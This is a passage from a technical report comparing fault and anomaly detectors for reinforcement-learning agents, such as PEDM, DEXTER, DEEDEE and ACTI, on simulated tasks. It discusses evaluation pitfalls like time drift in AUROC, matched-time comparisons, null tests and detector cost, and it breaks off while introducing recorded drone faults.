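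AUROC still compares every faulty score with every clean one, including step 5 of the faulty run with step 8 of the clean run, so fault B gets only 0.63 even though it raises the score at every altered step. The share of steps that score higher than their clean counterparts is more sensitive, but it would also be 100% if the fault raised each score by a millionth, far too little to trigger an alarm. Reporting both numbers helps avoid both misreadings.

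An operator can't compare a live run with a matching unperturbed run, so a detector that scores well on matched runs still needs a way to handle drift. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, sets its alarm threshold at each step to the average score of successful runs at that step, plus a margin based on how much those scores usually vary. This works best when events happen at the same steps in every episode. A lander that descends faster than usual could touch down while the threshold is still low, and the impact would then set off a false alarm.

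### Testing on runs with no fault

A null run measures the drift directly. The tester takes clean runs, labels the steps after the usual onset as anomalous even though nothing happened, and computes the ordinary AUROC within each run. Without drift, the average should be about 0.5. Mittag and colleagues obtained these values on LunarLander:

| Detector | AUROC with no fault | 95% interval | Highest possible adjusted AUROC |
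|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | 0.812 | 0.761 to 0.865 | 0.69 |
| PEDM | 0.675 | 0.624 to 0.726 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 | 0.623 to 0.712 | 0.83 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 | 0.578 to 0.748 | 0.84 |
| Window statistics | 0.642 | 0.577 to 0.713 | 0.86 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 | 0.528 to 0.738 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 | 0.391 to 0.530 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.376 | 0.267 to 0.492 | 1.00 |

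Six of the eight detectors gave higher scores later in the episode. The density detector's scores fell, perhaps because many flights end near the landing pad, where the clean data are dense. Comparing scores within a run would therefore make this detector look worse than it is.

Averaged over the nine faults, the Lyapunov detector scored 0.901 in the within-run comparison, close to PEDM's 0.935. With matched steps, the Lyapunov detector's score fell to 0.539 and PEDM's to 0.874. Nearly all of the Lyapunov detector's original margin above chance came from the passage of time, while PEDM kept most of its margin.

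The last column of the table is this report's own calculation. It concerns a correction that Mittag and colleagues provide for the ordinary AUROC:

adjusted AUROC = raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5

The formula's results are cut off at 0 and 1. For the Lyapunov detector, the formula gives 0.901 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.589, reasonably close to the matched value. For PEDM, it gives 0.760, which is 0.114 below the matched value.

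The formula treats the effects of drift and detection as additive, but a raw AUROC can't exceed 1. If a fault pushed all of PEDM's scores above every earlier score, its raw AUROC would be 1.00 but its adjusted AUROC would be only 0.83. The density detector, by contrast, needs a raw AUROC of only 0.876 to reach an adjusted 1.00. The adjustment alone can therefore change how detectors rank. Mittag and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic to report alongside the raw AUROC.

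Null runs are most useful for results that lack matched clean runs, such as Danesh and Fern's. Anyone with their clean runs and fitted detectors could measure the drift without new simulations by labeling those runs with random onsets.

### The null test with ten policies

In the November study, 8 of the 15 detectors significantly separated the early from the late steps of clean runs, including PEDM and ACTI, Mittag and colleagues' own detector. Although statistically significant, ACTI's separation was probably small, because ACTI already corrects its scores for their normal level at each step.

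The gain from using actions fell from 0.09 in the single-policy pilot to 0.010 in the main study, which both added policies and matched the steps. Drift may also explain part of this drop.

ACTI failed the null test but its state-only version passed, so a within-episode comparison like the pilot's would probably favour ACTI. Mittag and colleagues could settle this by scoring the ten policies' existing runs both ways.

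A small gain from actions is also plausible because the policies in the study nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so a model that receives the state can mostly infer the action. Actions would carry more information under a more random policy.

Mittag and colleagues ran several further checks on the procedure itself:

- **Zero severity:** injecting a fault at severity zero reproduced the clean run exactly. This catches programs that alter the data even when they shouldn't.
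- **Shuffled actions:** mixing up the recorded actions left the state-only detector's scores unchanged, which confirms that it doesn't receive them by accident.
- **Swapped labels:** they divided each pair of runs into blocks of 25 steps and randomly swapped the "clean" and "faulty" labels in each block. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the resulting AUROCs with the real one. All 15 detectors did significantly better with the true labels, so matching had not removed the real signal.

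The swapping test is probably too lenient for detectors with a long memory. A running sum that happens to be high at step 200 may still be high at step 300, so neighbouring blocks are not independent. Swapping whole episodes would avoid this.

### What matching does not control

After an online fault, the agent responds and the clean and faulty runs diverge. At step 300, for example, the lander may be above the pad in the clean run and drifting sideways in the faulty one. The score compares different states at the same step, so it includes everything that followed from the fault. Mittag and colleagues include these consequences on purpose, because a deployed detector would also be exposed to them.

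For example, the density detector scored highest on the stuck actuator, but it only rates how unusual the current state is, so it might respond the same way to a gust of wind that pushed a lander with working actuators to the same place.

A tester could separate the fault from its consequences by adding a one-step control. At each step of the faulty run, the tester copies the lander's state into an unaltered simulator, applies the commanded action there and records the next state. PEDM then scores both the faulty transition and this normal one. If the faulty transition scores clearly higher, PEDM is responding to the altered physics or action. If both scores are equally high, it is responding to an unfamiliar state. The control requires a simulator that lets the tester set the complete state, including hidden variables.

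### Equal-capacity controls

A score may respond to the fault for a reason the detector's designers didn't intend. A new detector usually differs from older ones in several ways, and a better result doesn't show which difference was responsible. To test whether one component is responsible, researchers can compare the detector with an equal-capacity control, which lacks that component but has the same kind of network, training and score processing.

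The distinctive component of ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) is the contrast between its forward and backward networks. Mittag and colleagues hoped that this contrast would cancel out errors on steps that are hard to predict in both directions, leaving the errors caused by a fault. They tested this with ACTI-Forward, which is ACTI without the backward network.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay, in steps |
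|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Giving the networks the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Correcting for the normal score at each step instead of over the whole episode | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Adding a score for unusual combinations of state and action | −0.001 | +4.7 |
| Adding the backward network and the contrast | −0.002 | +2.2 |

(The figures for averaging and for the correction at each step come from the middle severity only. The others cover all five.)

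Contrasting the two networks, which gave ACTI its name, had no measurable benefit. The interval for its effect on AUROC runs from −0.004 to 0.001, so any gain on these faults is likely to be tiny. ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward network, raised its alarm about two steps sooner than ACTI and had a slightly higher AUPRC. A version with only the backward network did about as well as ACTI. Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward. They suggest that correcting the score at each step already removes much of the shared difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. The two networks' errors may also be correlated, since both learn from the same transitions.

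This control addresses the contrast, but the comparison with the study's plain next-state predictor is still uneven. Its network is half the size of ACTI's pair, and so about the same size as ACTI-Forward's. The predictor scored 0.911, while ACTI-Forward scored about 0.960, based on its reported difference from ACTI. The gap of 0.049 equals the combined gains from averaging and from correction at each step. The exact match is partly luck, because those gains were measured at one severity, but it suggests that most of the lead comes from how ACTI-Forward processes its scores. PEDM, as described, also scores each step separately, so giving it the same averaging and correction would show whether ACTI's lead of 0.041 over it has anything to do with the networks.

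### The same problems in time-series benchmarks

Researchers who work on anomalies in ordinary time series, such as server loads or spacecraft telemetry, found similar problems earlier. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) describes a "run-to-failure bias". Many recordings stop soon after the machine breaks, so a program that always labels the last point as anomalous has a good chance of being right. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) adds that this order may be natural, since machines more often go from working to failing than the reverse. A benchmark can keep the realistic order if it also compares the faulty runs with clean runs of the same length.

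Wu and Keogh also found that a single line of code could solve 316 of the 367 series in a popular benchmark from Yahoo. This shows that most of the anomalies are simple enough for a rule based on jumps or extreme values. It doesn't show that one fixed rule would find them all without labels, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series separately. They criticise test series in which more than half the points are anomalous, and in OOD-RL-Bench the share is 67%.

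Elapsed time can also change which method ranks first. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of failure detectors for robots, includes a clock among the six scores it compares. It ranks them on 397 complete runs, then again on the same runs cut off at a quarter of the maximum length. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Without the clock, the correlation was −0.80, but its interval ran from −1.00 to 0.20, so the five real detectors were too few to establish that their order reverses.

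Random scores are another control. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) counted how often random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 250 series. By AUROC, they did so on 4% of series with one attempt per series, 25% with the best of 10 attempts, and 60% with the best of 41. By the area under the precision-recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%, because anomalies were so rare that random scores seldom had good precision. Matched-time comparisons lack this protection, since half of their scores are anomalous. Averaging over many episodes makes a lucky result less likely, but a tester should still state how many seeds and settings they tried. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues limited this risk by fixing their three main comparisons before they had any results.

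A control can also fail to show a component's benefit because the benchmark contains no anomaly that requires the component. In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) examined eight benchmarks with several sensor channels each. They found no cases among 373 longer anomalies in which every channel stayed within its normal range and only the relations between channels changed.

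This result is easy to obtain because the test counts a channel as abnormal if it exceeds three standard deviations even once. With 38 independent, normally distributed channels and an anomaly lasting 100 steps, about ten readings would do so by chance. The second measure is more convincing because, on six of the eight benchmarks, at least one channel was out of range on 79% to 100% of the anomalous steps on average. Chance would give about 10% with 38 such channels.

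Pinet and colleagues then modified an existing detector so that it could use relations between channels. This brought no gain on seven of the benchmarks, but it raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.85 on artificial data in which only those relations changed. The real benchmarks therefore contained no changes in those relations for the detector to find.

The main comparison in the November study may have the same weakness, because states alone reveal most of its four faults well. Delayed observations on LunarLander are a better test of whether actions help. On that fault, Mittag and colleagues' state-only version scored 0.517, barely above chance, while ACTI scored about 0.68. No comparable fault exists yet for the forward-backward contrast, so the contrast may still reveal faults that other signals miss.

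## Comparing kinds of detector

A detector can find a fault only if the fault changes something the detector computes. In the table below, s is the current state. The last two columns follow from the formulas, and most test results agree with them.

| Kind | Score at each step | Should catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) | Unusual values or combinations of readings | Delays, small changes in physics |
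| Kernel density | −log p(s) | Readings that fall in a gap between clean states | The same, and most faults when there are many readings |
| Autoencoder | Squared distance between s and its rebuilt copy | Broken relations between readings | Delays, faults that it rebuilds well |
| Next-state prediction | Gap between the predicted and the actual next state | Changed physics, jumps in a reading | Slow sensor drift, correlated noise |
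| Model disagreement | Variance of several models' predictions | Unfamiliar states and actions | Changed physics in familiar states |
| Window statistics | How unusual the averages, spreads and so on of the last few steps are | Noise, frozen readings, correlated noise | Delays |
| CUSUM on raw states | Running sum of each reading's distance from its average | A lasting shift to one side | Noise around an unchanged level |

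### Scores from a single state

The Mahalanobis detector scores a state using the average μ of the clean states and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the readings vary together. Suppose a lander's height and falling speed have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is 4.2. If the height is two above and the speed two below, the score is 80, although each reading is equally far from its average in both cases.

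Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every clean state and adds the bumps up to get the density p(s). This lets it find gaps inside the normal range. For example, a lander's leg-contact flag is always 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.5 lies in a gap. The Mahalanobis distance would miss this reading because 0.5 is close to the average.

With more readings, however, the clean states lie further apart and nearly every new state falls in a gap. In the November study, Mittag and colleagues found that density did better than Mahalanobis distance in LunarLander and Acrobot, which have eight and six readings, but worse in the three robot tasks, which have 17 to 45. On Humanoid, the AUROCs were 0.67 for density and 0.96 for Mahalanobis distance.

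An autoencoder compresses the state through a narrow network layer and then reconstructs it. It can learn relations such as the one between height and speed, but a flexible network may also reconstruct faulty readings well.

In these tests, none of these detectors took the order of the steps into account. All three scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on delayed observations in LunarLander.

### Scores from prediction errors

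Danesh and Fern's main detector is the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). It has a separate network for each reading. Each network has a memory of earlier observations and samples several possible values for the next reading. Five such models with eight samples each give 40 predictions, and the score is the average absolute gap between these and the actual observation. RIQN doesn't receive the agent's actions.

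PEDM receives the state and the action. Each of its five networks outputs an average and a variance for every reading of the next state, and PEDM draws 200 samples from each network. The score is the squared error of the closest of these 1,000 samples, so a single accurate sample is enough to make a step look normal. Haider and colleagues found that using the smallest error worked better than using the average, median or largest. They note that with enough samples, one would land close to any outcome, even an anomalous one, but 200 per network did not cause this problem.

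ACTI-Forward, which Mittag and colleagues recommend over their full ACTI detector, uses one network to predict the change in the state. It then processes the error in three steps:

1. It computes how improbable the error is under a normal distribution fitted to clean errors. Up to a constant, this is half the Mahalanobis distance of the error.
2. It subtracts the normal value for that step of the episode, divides by the normal spread and drops the sign.
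3. It averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Because the detector drops the sign, both unusually small and unusually large errors raise the score. It could therefore probably detect 1-step correlated noise, which can shrink prediction errors, but nobody has published that test.

### Why disagreement is a weak substitute

A disagreement detector also trains several next-state models, but it scores how much their predictions differ from one another and never compares them with what happened. If gravity doubles while the lander is in a familiar state, the models receive the same state and action as before and make the same predictions. The score can rise only after the new gravity has carried the lander into an unfamiliar state.

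Haider and colleagues tested this directly by scoring PEDM's samples by their variance instead of their error. On severe faults, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 in CartPole and from 0.89 to 0.48 in Reacher. They suspect that the models often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. Disagreement also did worse in the November results, scoring 0.59 to PEDM's 0.95 when Mittag and colleagues scaled the dynamics of Acrobot.

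### Scores from a window of steps

DEXTER takes the last ten values of each reading and computes 794 statistics from them, including the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It scores these statistics with a separate isolation forest for each reading and averages the scores. Each tree in a forest repeatedly splits the clean data at random values, and an unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits.

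DEEDEE keeps the forests but replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the newest value is to the earlier ones:

similarity = c × exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of squared differences between the newest value and each earlier value, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change how an isolation forest splits it, so c should have no effect, though Aljaafari and colleagues list it as a setting that needs tuning.

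Both detectors rate each reading separately, so they can miss a fault that only breaks the relation between two readings. Averaging also weakens the signal from a fault in a single sensor. If one of Humanoid's 45 readings fails, the overall score rises by only 1/45 of the increase in that reading's forest score. Taking the highest forest score instead would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

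The "window statistics" detector in the 2026 studies also uses only a few simple features, such as averages, spreads and successive differences, but scores the features of all readings together.

### CUSUM on raw states

The CUSUM detector in the November study adds up how far each reading lies above or below its clean average and reports the largest sum. It works for a sensor that reads too high from the onset onward. But on shuffled readings it scored between 0.37 and 0.48 in five environments, so the altered steps looked more normal than the clean ones. A clean reading often stays on one side of its average for many steps, which builds up a large sum. Shuffling mixes high and low values, which cancel when added.

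### RIQN against simpler predictors, 2021

Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with three other models: a variant that averages its samples before predicting further ahead, a recurrent network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest was usually the weakest on sensor faults. Because all four models predict later observations from earlier ones, the comparison supports RIQN's design but doesn't show that prediction works better than other approaches.

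### PEDM on its own suite, 2023

Haider and colleagues collected 50 clean episodes per task, fitted the detectors on 45 and used five for thresholds. They tested each fault on 100 episodes with random onsets. These are the average AUROCs for severe faults:

| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
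| Nearest neighbours | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent predictor with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isolation forest on states | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

PEDM's lead over the best simple detector is 0.31 in CartPole, 0.12 in Reacher, 0.04 in Pusher and zero in HalfCheetah. The CartPole lead is probably inflated. Haider and colleagues explain that the cart first moves from its starting position to a stable one and stays there. Few clean steps look like this opening phase, so density-based detectors score it higher than the later altered steps. A matched-time comparison would drop most of these opening steps. The simple detectors would still struggle, because the CartPole agent corrects the disturbance and stays in familiar states, but they might no longer score below chance.

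They also ran PEDM on Danesh and Fern's four sensor faults. PEDM's average score in each environment ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, and RIQN's ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. They took the RIQN figures from the original publication. PEDM scored higher than RIQN in three environments and lower in four.

However, the agents' rewards suggest that the two detectors did not face the same faults. Under sensor noise, Danesh and Fern's LunarLander agent earned 186 points, while Haider and colleagues' agent lost 129. Under sensor drift, Danesh and Fern's agent earned 129 points and Haider and colleagues' agent earned 193. PEDM also detected drift less well than any other fault, with an AUROC of 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 in Walker2D. PEDM therefore had an easier test on noise and perhaps a harder one on drift.

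### DEXTER against PEDM, 2024

DEXTER clearly won on correlated noise, but Nasvytis and colleagues also tested both detectors on the five faults of Haider and colleagues in CartPole and Reacher. PEDM did better on all the severe faults except body mass in Reacher, while DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this because DEXTER needs a longer window of data, and they suggest combining the two detectors.

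DEXTER's success on minor faults is suspect. These faults are tiny, yet DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten, and it mostly scored lower on severe versions of the same faults. A detector that responds to a fault should score higher when the fault is more severe.

A likely explanation is that Nasvytis and colleagues reverse any AUROC below 0.5. DEXTER rates its windows with isolation forests, and in the 2023 tests a plain isolation forest scored far below chance on CartPole's minor faults because of the opening phase. Reversing its AUROC gives nearly the same numbers as DEXTER's in CartPole:

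| Task and severity | PEDM, 2024 | DEXTER, 2024 | Isolation forest, 2023 | Isolation forest, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| CartPole, severe | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Reacher, minor | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Reacher, severe | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The match is poorer in Reacher. DEXTER with CUSUM also raised alarms on minor faults, after an average of 42 to 54 steps. Falling scores could not have triggered these alarms, but their timing hardly depends on the fault, so they could be false. Running both detectors on episodes without a fault would show whether they are. Until someone does, the result weakly supports using DEXTER on small physics changes.

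### Two features against 794, 2025

On correlated noise, DEEDEE did about as well as DEXTER in CartPole and mostly better in Reacher. On the faults from Haider and colleagues in Pusher and Reacher, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in three comparisons, tied in five and lost in 12, according to the figures Aljaafari and colleagues published. Most of the differences were small.

Two of DEEDEE's losses appear to come from copying errors. For body mass in Reacher, Aljaafari and colleagues give DEXTER's scores as 0.85 (minor) and 0.88 (severe), but Nasvytis and colleagues had published 0.71 and 0.73. DEXTER's other eight Reacher figures are identical in both papers, and 0.85 and 0.88 are also its figures for body mass in Pusher. With the original numbers, DEEDEE wins four of the 20 tests, ties five and loses 11, and the averages are 0.76 for DEEDEE and 0.77 for DEXTER. The errors made DEEDEE look worse, so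 they do not undermine the claim that two features can nearly match 794.

The Pusher results have the same problem as DEXTER's scores on minor faults. DEXTER scored 0.85 and PEDM scored 0.80 on action noise, action offset and external force, whether the fault was minor or severe. In Haider and colleagues' tests, however, PEDM averaged 0.58 on Pusher's minor faults. Since each detector's score was the same across these faults, the scores probably reflect something common to all the runs.

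The November study, which had matched clean runs, provides better evidence for simple features. Its window-statistics detector beat DEXTER in five of six environments, although DEXTER had a slightly higher overall average only because it did much better in Acrobot. The study did not test DEEDEE.

### The 2026 comparisons

The July column in this table shows Mittag and colleagues' average over nine faults in LunarLander. The other columns are from the November study, which tested 15 detectors on noise, dropout, regime switch and a stuck actuator. The last column also includes Breakout. All figures are matched-time AUROCs.

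| Detector | July | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | – | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Single next-state predictor | – | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.905 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.898 |
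| Model disagreement | 0.720 | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.827 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.740 |
| Density | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.715 |

The ranking of detectors changes a good deal between environments, so testing on only one can mislead. Window statistics scored higher than PEDM on LunarLander and close to it on HalfCheetah, at 0.96, but they scored only 0.70 on Acrobot, where PEDM scored 0.90. Acrobot's two links swing quickly through a wide range of positions, so averages and spreads over a few steps probably vary a lot even in clean runs. The next state still follows closely from the current state and action, so a prediction detector can still work.

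PEDM's elaborate design added little here. The single next-state predictor uses one ordinary network and no sampling, but it scored only 0.006 below PEDM on average and slightly above it in LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout. PEDM was clearly better only in the three robot tasks. This fits the 2023 paper, in which Haider and colleagues showed the ensemble's benefit on HalfCheetah.

ACTI's lead over PEDM is about as large as ACTI's gain from averaging scores over 20 steps, which PEDM apparently doesn't do. The mean results that Mittag and colleagues report allow a rough check of whether this averaging explains the lead. PEDM scored 0.827 at the weakest of the five severities, so its mean over the other four must be about 0.94. ACTI without averaging scored 0.929 at the middle severity, so the two detectors may be about equal there when both score single steps. ACTI's larger lead at the weakest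 severity, 0.096, accounts for almost half of its overall lead. It is unclear how much of that would remain if PEDM's scores were averaged too.

### The best detector for each fault

This table combines the July results with the later tests. "ACTI" includes its variants, such as the one without actions.

| Fault | Best in July, LunarLander | Best in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Window statistics, 0.999 | – |
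| Random dropout | Window statistics, 0.998 | – |
| Shuffled readings | Window statistics, 0.999 | ACTI, 0.96 to 0.99 in five environments |
| Regime switch | Density, 0.997 | – |
| Delayed observations | PEDM, 0.697 | LunarLander: PEDM, 0.733. Breakout: DEXTER with CUSUM, 0.720 |
| Stuck actuator | Density, 0.919 | – |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM, 0.927 | LunarLander: ACTI, 0.805. Acrobot: ACTI, 0.96. Breakout: window statistics, 0.917 |
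| Gradual drift in the dynamics | PEDM, 0.869 | LunarLander: PEDM, 0.729. Acrobot: ACTI, above 0.89. Breakout: window statistics, 0.847 |
| Change tied to one action | PEDM, 0.636 | Acrobot: ACTI, 0.645. Breakout: ACTI, 0.897 |
| Correlated noise | – | DEXTER or DEEDEE, depending on the task |
| Severe changes to mass, force or actions | – | PEDM, 0.85 to 0.96 in four tasks |

Several rows have no second result because the November study doesn't break down its main average by fault. The July figures for dynamics scaling are higher than the November ones partly because they come from a single strong setting instead of five severities.

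Before the July test, Mittag and colleagues wrote down which detector they expected to do well on each kind of fault. They were right about density on the regime switch and PEDM on changed dynamics. They also expected Mahalanobis distance to do well on displaced readings, but it did not lead on any fault. It came close on the regime switch, with 0.981.

The last fault, a change tied to one action, was designed to favor detectors that use actions. In Breakout, however, the ACTI variant without actions scored highest at 0.897, followed by full ACTI at 0.894, while PEDM, which uses actions, scored 0.600. The fault must have left clear traces in the sequence of states. In Acrobot, every detector scored 0.65 or less. A fault's name is therefore a poor guide to what it tests, and a tester should compare detectors that use actions with ones that don't before drawing conclusions about them.

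### Who designed the test

Most suites were published with the detector that scored highest on them, so a detector's results on other teams' suites are more informative. This pairing isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since a team that finds a weakness in older detectors will naturally build both a test for it and a fix.

| Detector | On its designers' own suite | On other teams' suites |
|---|---|---|
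| RIQN | 0.91 to 0.95 on sensor faults | 0.42 to 0.67 on the severe faults of 2023 |
| PEDM | First or tied for first on severe faults in all four tasks | First of eight in July 2026, fourth of 15 in November, near chance on most correlated noise |
| DEXTER | First in 30 of 32 tests with correlated noise | Sixth of 15 in November 2026 |
| DEEDEE | No suite of its own | Mixed results against DEXTER |
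| ACTI | First of 15 | Not yet tested |

PEDM has the best record on tests that its designers did not choose. Its first place in July is stronger evidence than most, because Mittag and colleagues had no detector of their own in that comparison. ACTI's result comes from its designers' own suite, though with safeguards such as severities fixed in advance. DEEDEE's tests are not fully independent either, because one of its authors also worked on DEXTER.

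Rerunning another team's detector can also make a comparison less fair. RIQN's low scores in 2023 may partly be due to Haider and colleagues' implementation of it. The November study also used a reimplementation of DEXTER. A fair comparison would use each team's own code, or first show that the new version reproduces a published score.

### Monitoring the reward

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* compares monitoring only the reward, which directly measures how well the agent is doing, with monitoring statistics on how the agent's observations, actions and their results relate to each other. The statistics detected 89.3% of the perturbations, and the reward detected 44.0%.

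Some of the perturbations that the reward monitor missed may have been harmless. If only harmful changes count, not flagging them was correct. The percentages are also comparable only if both monitors have the same false alarm rate.

Still, the reward is probably slow to reveal faults. In CartPole it is the same at every step until the pole falls, so it contains no information about a fault before the episode ends. PEDM detected the severe faults that Haider and colleagues injected in CartPole, although these reduced the agent's reward by only 2%.

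Random variation between episodes makes small losses even harder to detect. If the standard deviation of the episode reward is 10% of its average, an operator would need to average about 155 episodes to detect a 2% loss four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a 15% loss, which the severe faults caused for the HalfCheetah agent, would take three episodes.

Monitoring the reward reveals faults that state-based detectors can't detect. In one check from the November study, Mittag and colleagues changed only the recorded rewards. None of the 15 detectors uses rewards as input, so their scores didn't change, while a CUSUM on the reward scored 0.51 at low severity and 0.96 at high severity. Where the reward is available after training, a reward monitor is therefore a useful addition, mainly for measuring whether a detected change does harm.

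### Computing cost

Mittag and colleagues measured how long each detector took to fit on one policy's clean data and to score one step. The times are medians over the six environments, and a microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Detector | Time to fit | Time to score one step |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.003 s | 0.04 µs |
| CUSUM | 0.05 s | 2.6 µs |
| Window statistics | 0.7 s | 14 µs |
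| Density | 0.8 s | 38 µs |
| Single next-state predictor | 3.8 s | 0.6 µs |
| Autoencoder | 4.7 s | 0.6 µs |
| ACTI | 7.3 s | 1.7 µs |
| Model disagreement | 17 s | 2.9 µs |
| PEDM | 44 s | 222 µs |
| DEXTER | 980 s | 18,439 µs |

ACTI scores a step about 127 times as fast as PEDM, but the difference won't matter for many machines. A CartPole step lasts 20,000 µs, and PEDM would use about 1% of that. DEXTER would need almost the whole step at its median speed, and in Breakout, with 128 readings, it took 117,000 µs per step. These times come from scoring complete recorded episodes. Networks are usually slower per step when the steps arrive one at a time, so the fastest times in the table are probably too low for live use.

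DEEDEE avoids DEXTER's slowest step, computing the 794 statistics. On 45 Pusher episodes of 100 steps, Aljaafari and colleagues measured training times of about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. That difference matters more than scoring speed to a tester who has to refit the detector for ten policies in several environments.

### Choosing for a given list of faults

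The average AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a detector if the machine can suffer only some of the averaged faults. In July, window statistics averaged 0.84 but scored 0.53 on delayed observations and 0.49 on the main-engine fault. An engineer who worries mainly about a slow data link needs the delay row rather than the average, and no detector does well on it. Time stamps on the sensor messages would catch that fault far more reliably than any of these detectors.

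For other faults, it makes sense to start with the cheapest method that could work:

- **Dead, frozen or out-of-range sensors:** simple checks for impossible values and exact repetition, then window statistics for noise and dropouts.
- **A lasting shift in the readings:** Mahalanobis distance, or density if there are fewer than about ten readings.
- **Changed mass, friction or motor strength:** a next-state predictor that receives the action, with its scores corrected for the normal level at each step and averaged over several steps. ACTI-Forward is the tested version of this. PEDM is worth trying on complex robots.
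- **Correlated noise:** DEEDEE, or DEXTER if there is time to compute its statistics.
- **Unknown faults:** a next-state predictor together with window statistics, since each is strong on faults where the other is weak.

Disagreement and CUSUM on raw states rank last because, in these tests, another detector that used similar or less compute nearly always did better. CUSUM is still useful for adding up a prediction detector's scores.

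Letting each detector raise its own alarm usually works better than averaging their scores. If window statistics respond strongly to a noisy sensor and the predictor responds only weakly, averaging hides part of the signal. But separate alarms can increase the false alarm rate, since two detectors that each raise a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes can together raise one in up to 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the engineer can allow each detector 0.5%, but confirming such a rate takes about 600 clean episodes without a false alarm.

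The engineer should then inject every fault on the list into runs of the actual policy and count how many each detector catches that the others miss. Any detector that catches nothing extra should be removed, because it still uses up part of the false-alarm allowance. It is best to select detectors using some of the faults and severities and check the selection on others, since with 15 detectors to choose from, one is likely to look good on a short list of faults by luck.

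## Judging whether a result will hold on a deployed agent

An engineer who chooses a detector for its benchmark score assumes that it will also do well on faults nobody injected. A researcher could check this by ranking the same detectors on injected faults and on faults recorded from a real machine, then comparing the rankings. None of the suites from 2021 to 2026 includes such a comparison. They all run in simulators, and the testers programmed every fault. Mittag and colleagues say that their matched-time comparison is an evaluation protocol, and that a deployed detector would still need its own threshold calibration and false-alarm monitoring.

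### How much two rankings could show

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. For n detectors it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. With eight detectors, as in the July study, the correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

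Suppose the detector that ranked first on injected faults falls to sixth on real ones, and the five behind it each move up one place. The squared rank differences sum to 25 + 5 = 30, so the correlation is 0.64, which is not significant even though the other seven detectors kept their relative order. If the top detector falls only to fifth, the correlation is 0.76, which is significant, but an engineer who had picked that detector would have only the fifth-best one.

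A study this small would also miss most moderate relationships. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. With 15 detectors, the correlation needed for significance drops to about 0.52. But several of the 15 in the November study are variants of ACTI whose ranks tend to move together, so the full set provides less information than 15 unrelated detectors would.

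### Recorded faults on drones

Public flight records are one source of faults from physical machines, although researchers caused many of these faults on purpose. For *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) injected faults online while flying a model plane with a two-metre wingspan. They modified its autopilot so that a command from the ground could switch off the engine or hold a control surface in one position. A safety pilot could take over at any time, which restored all the controls.

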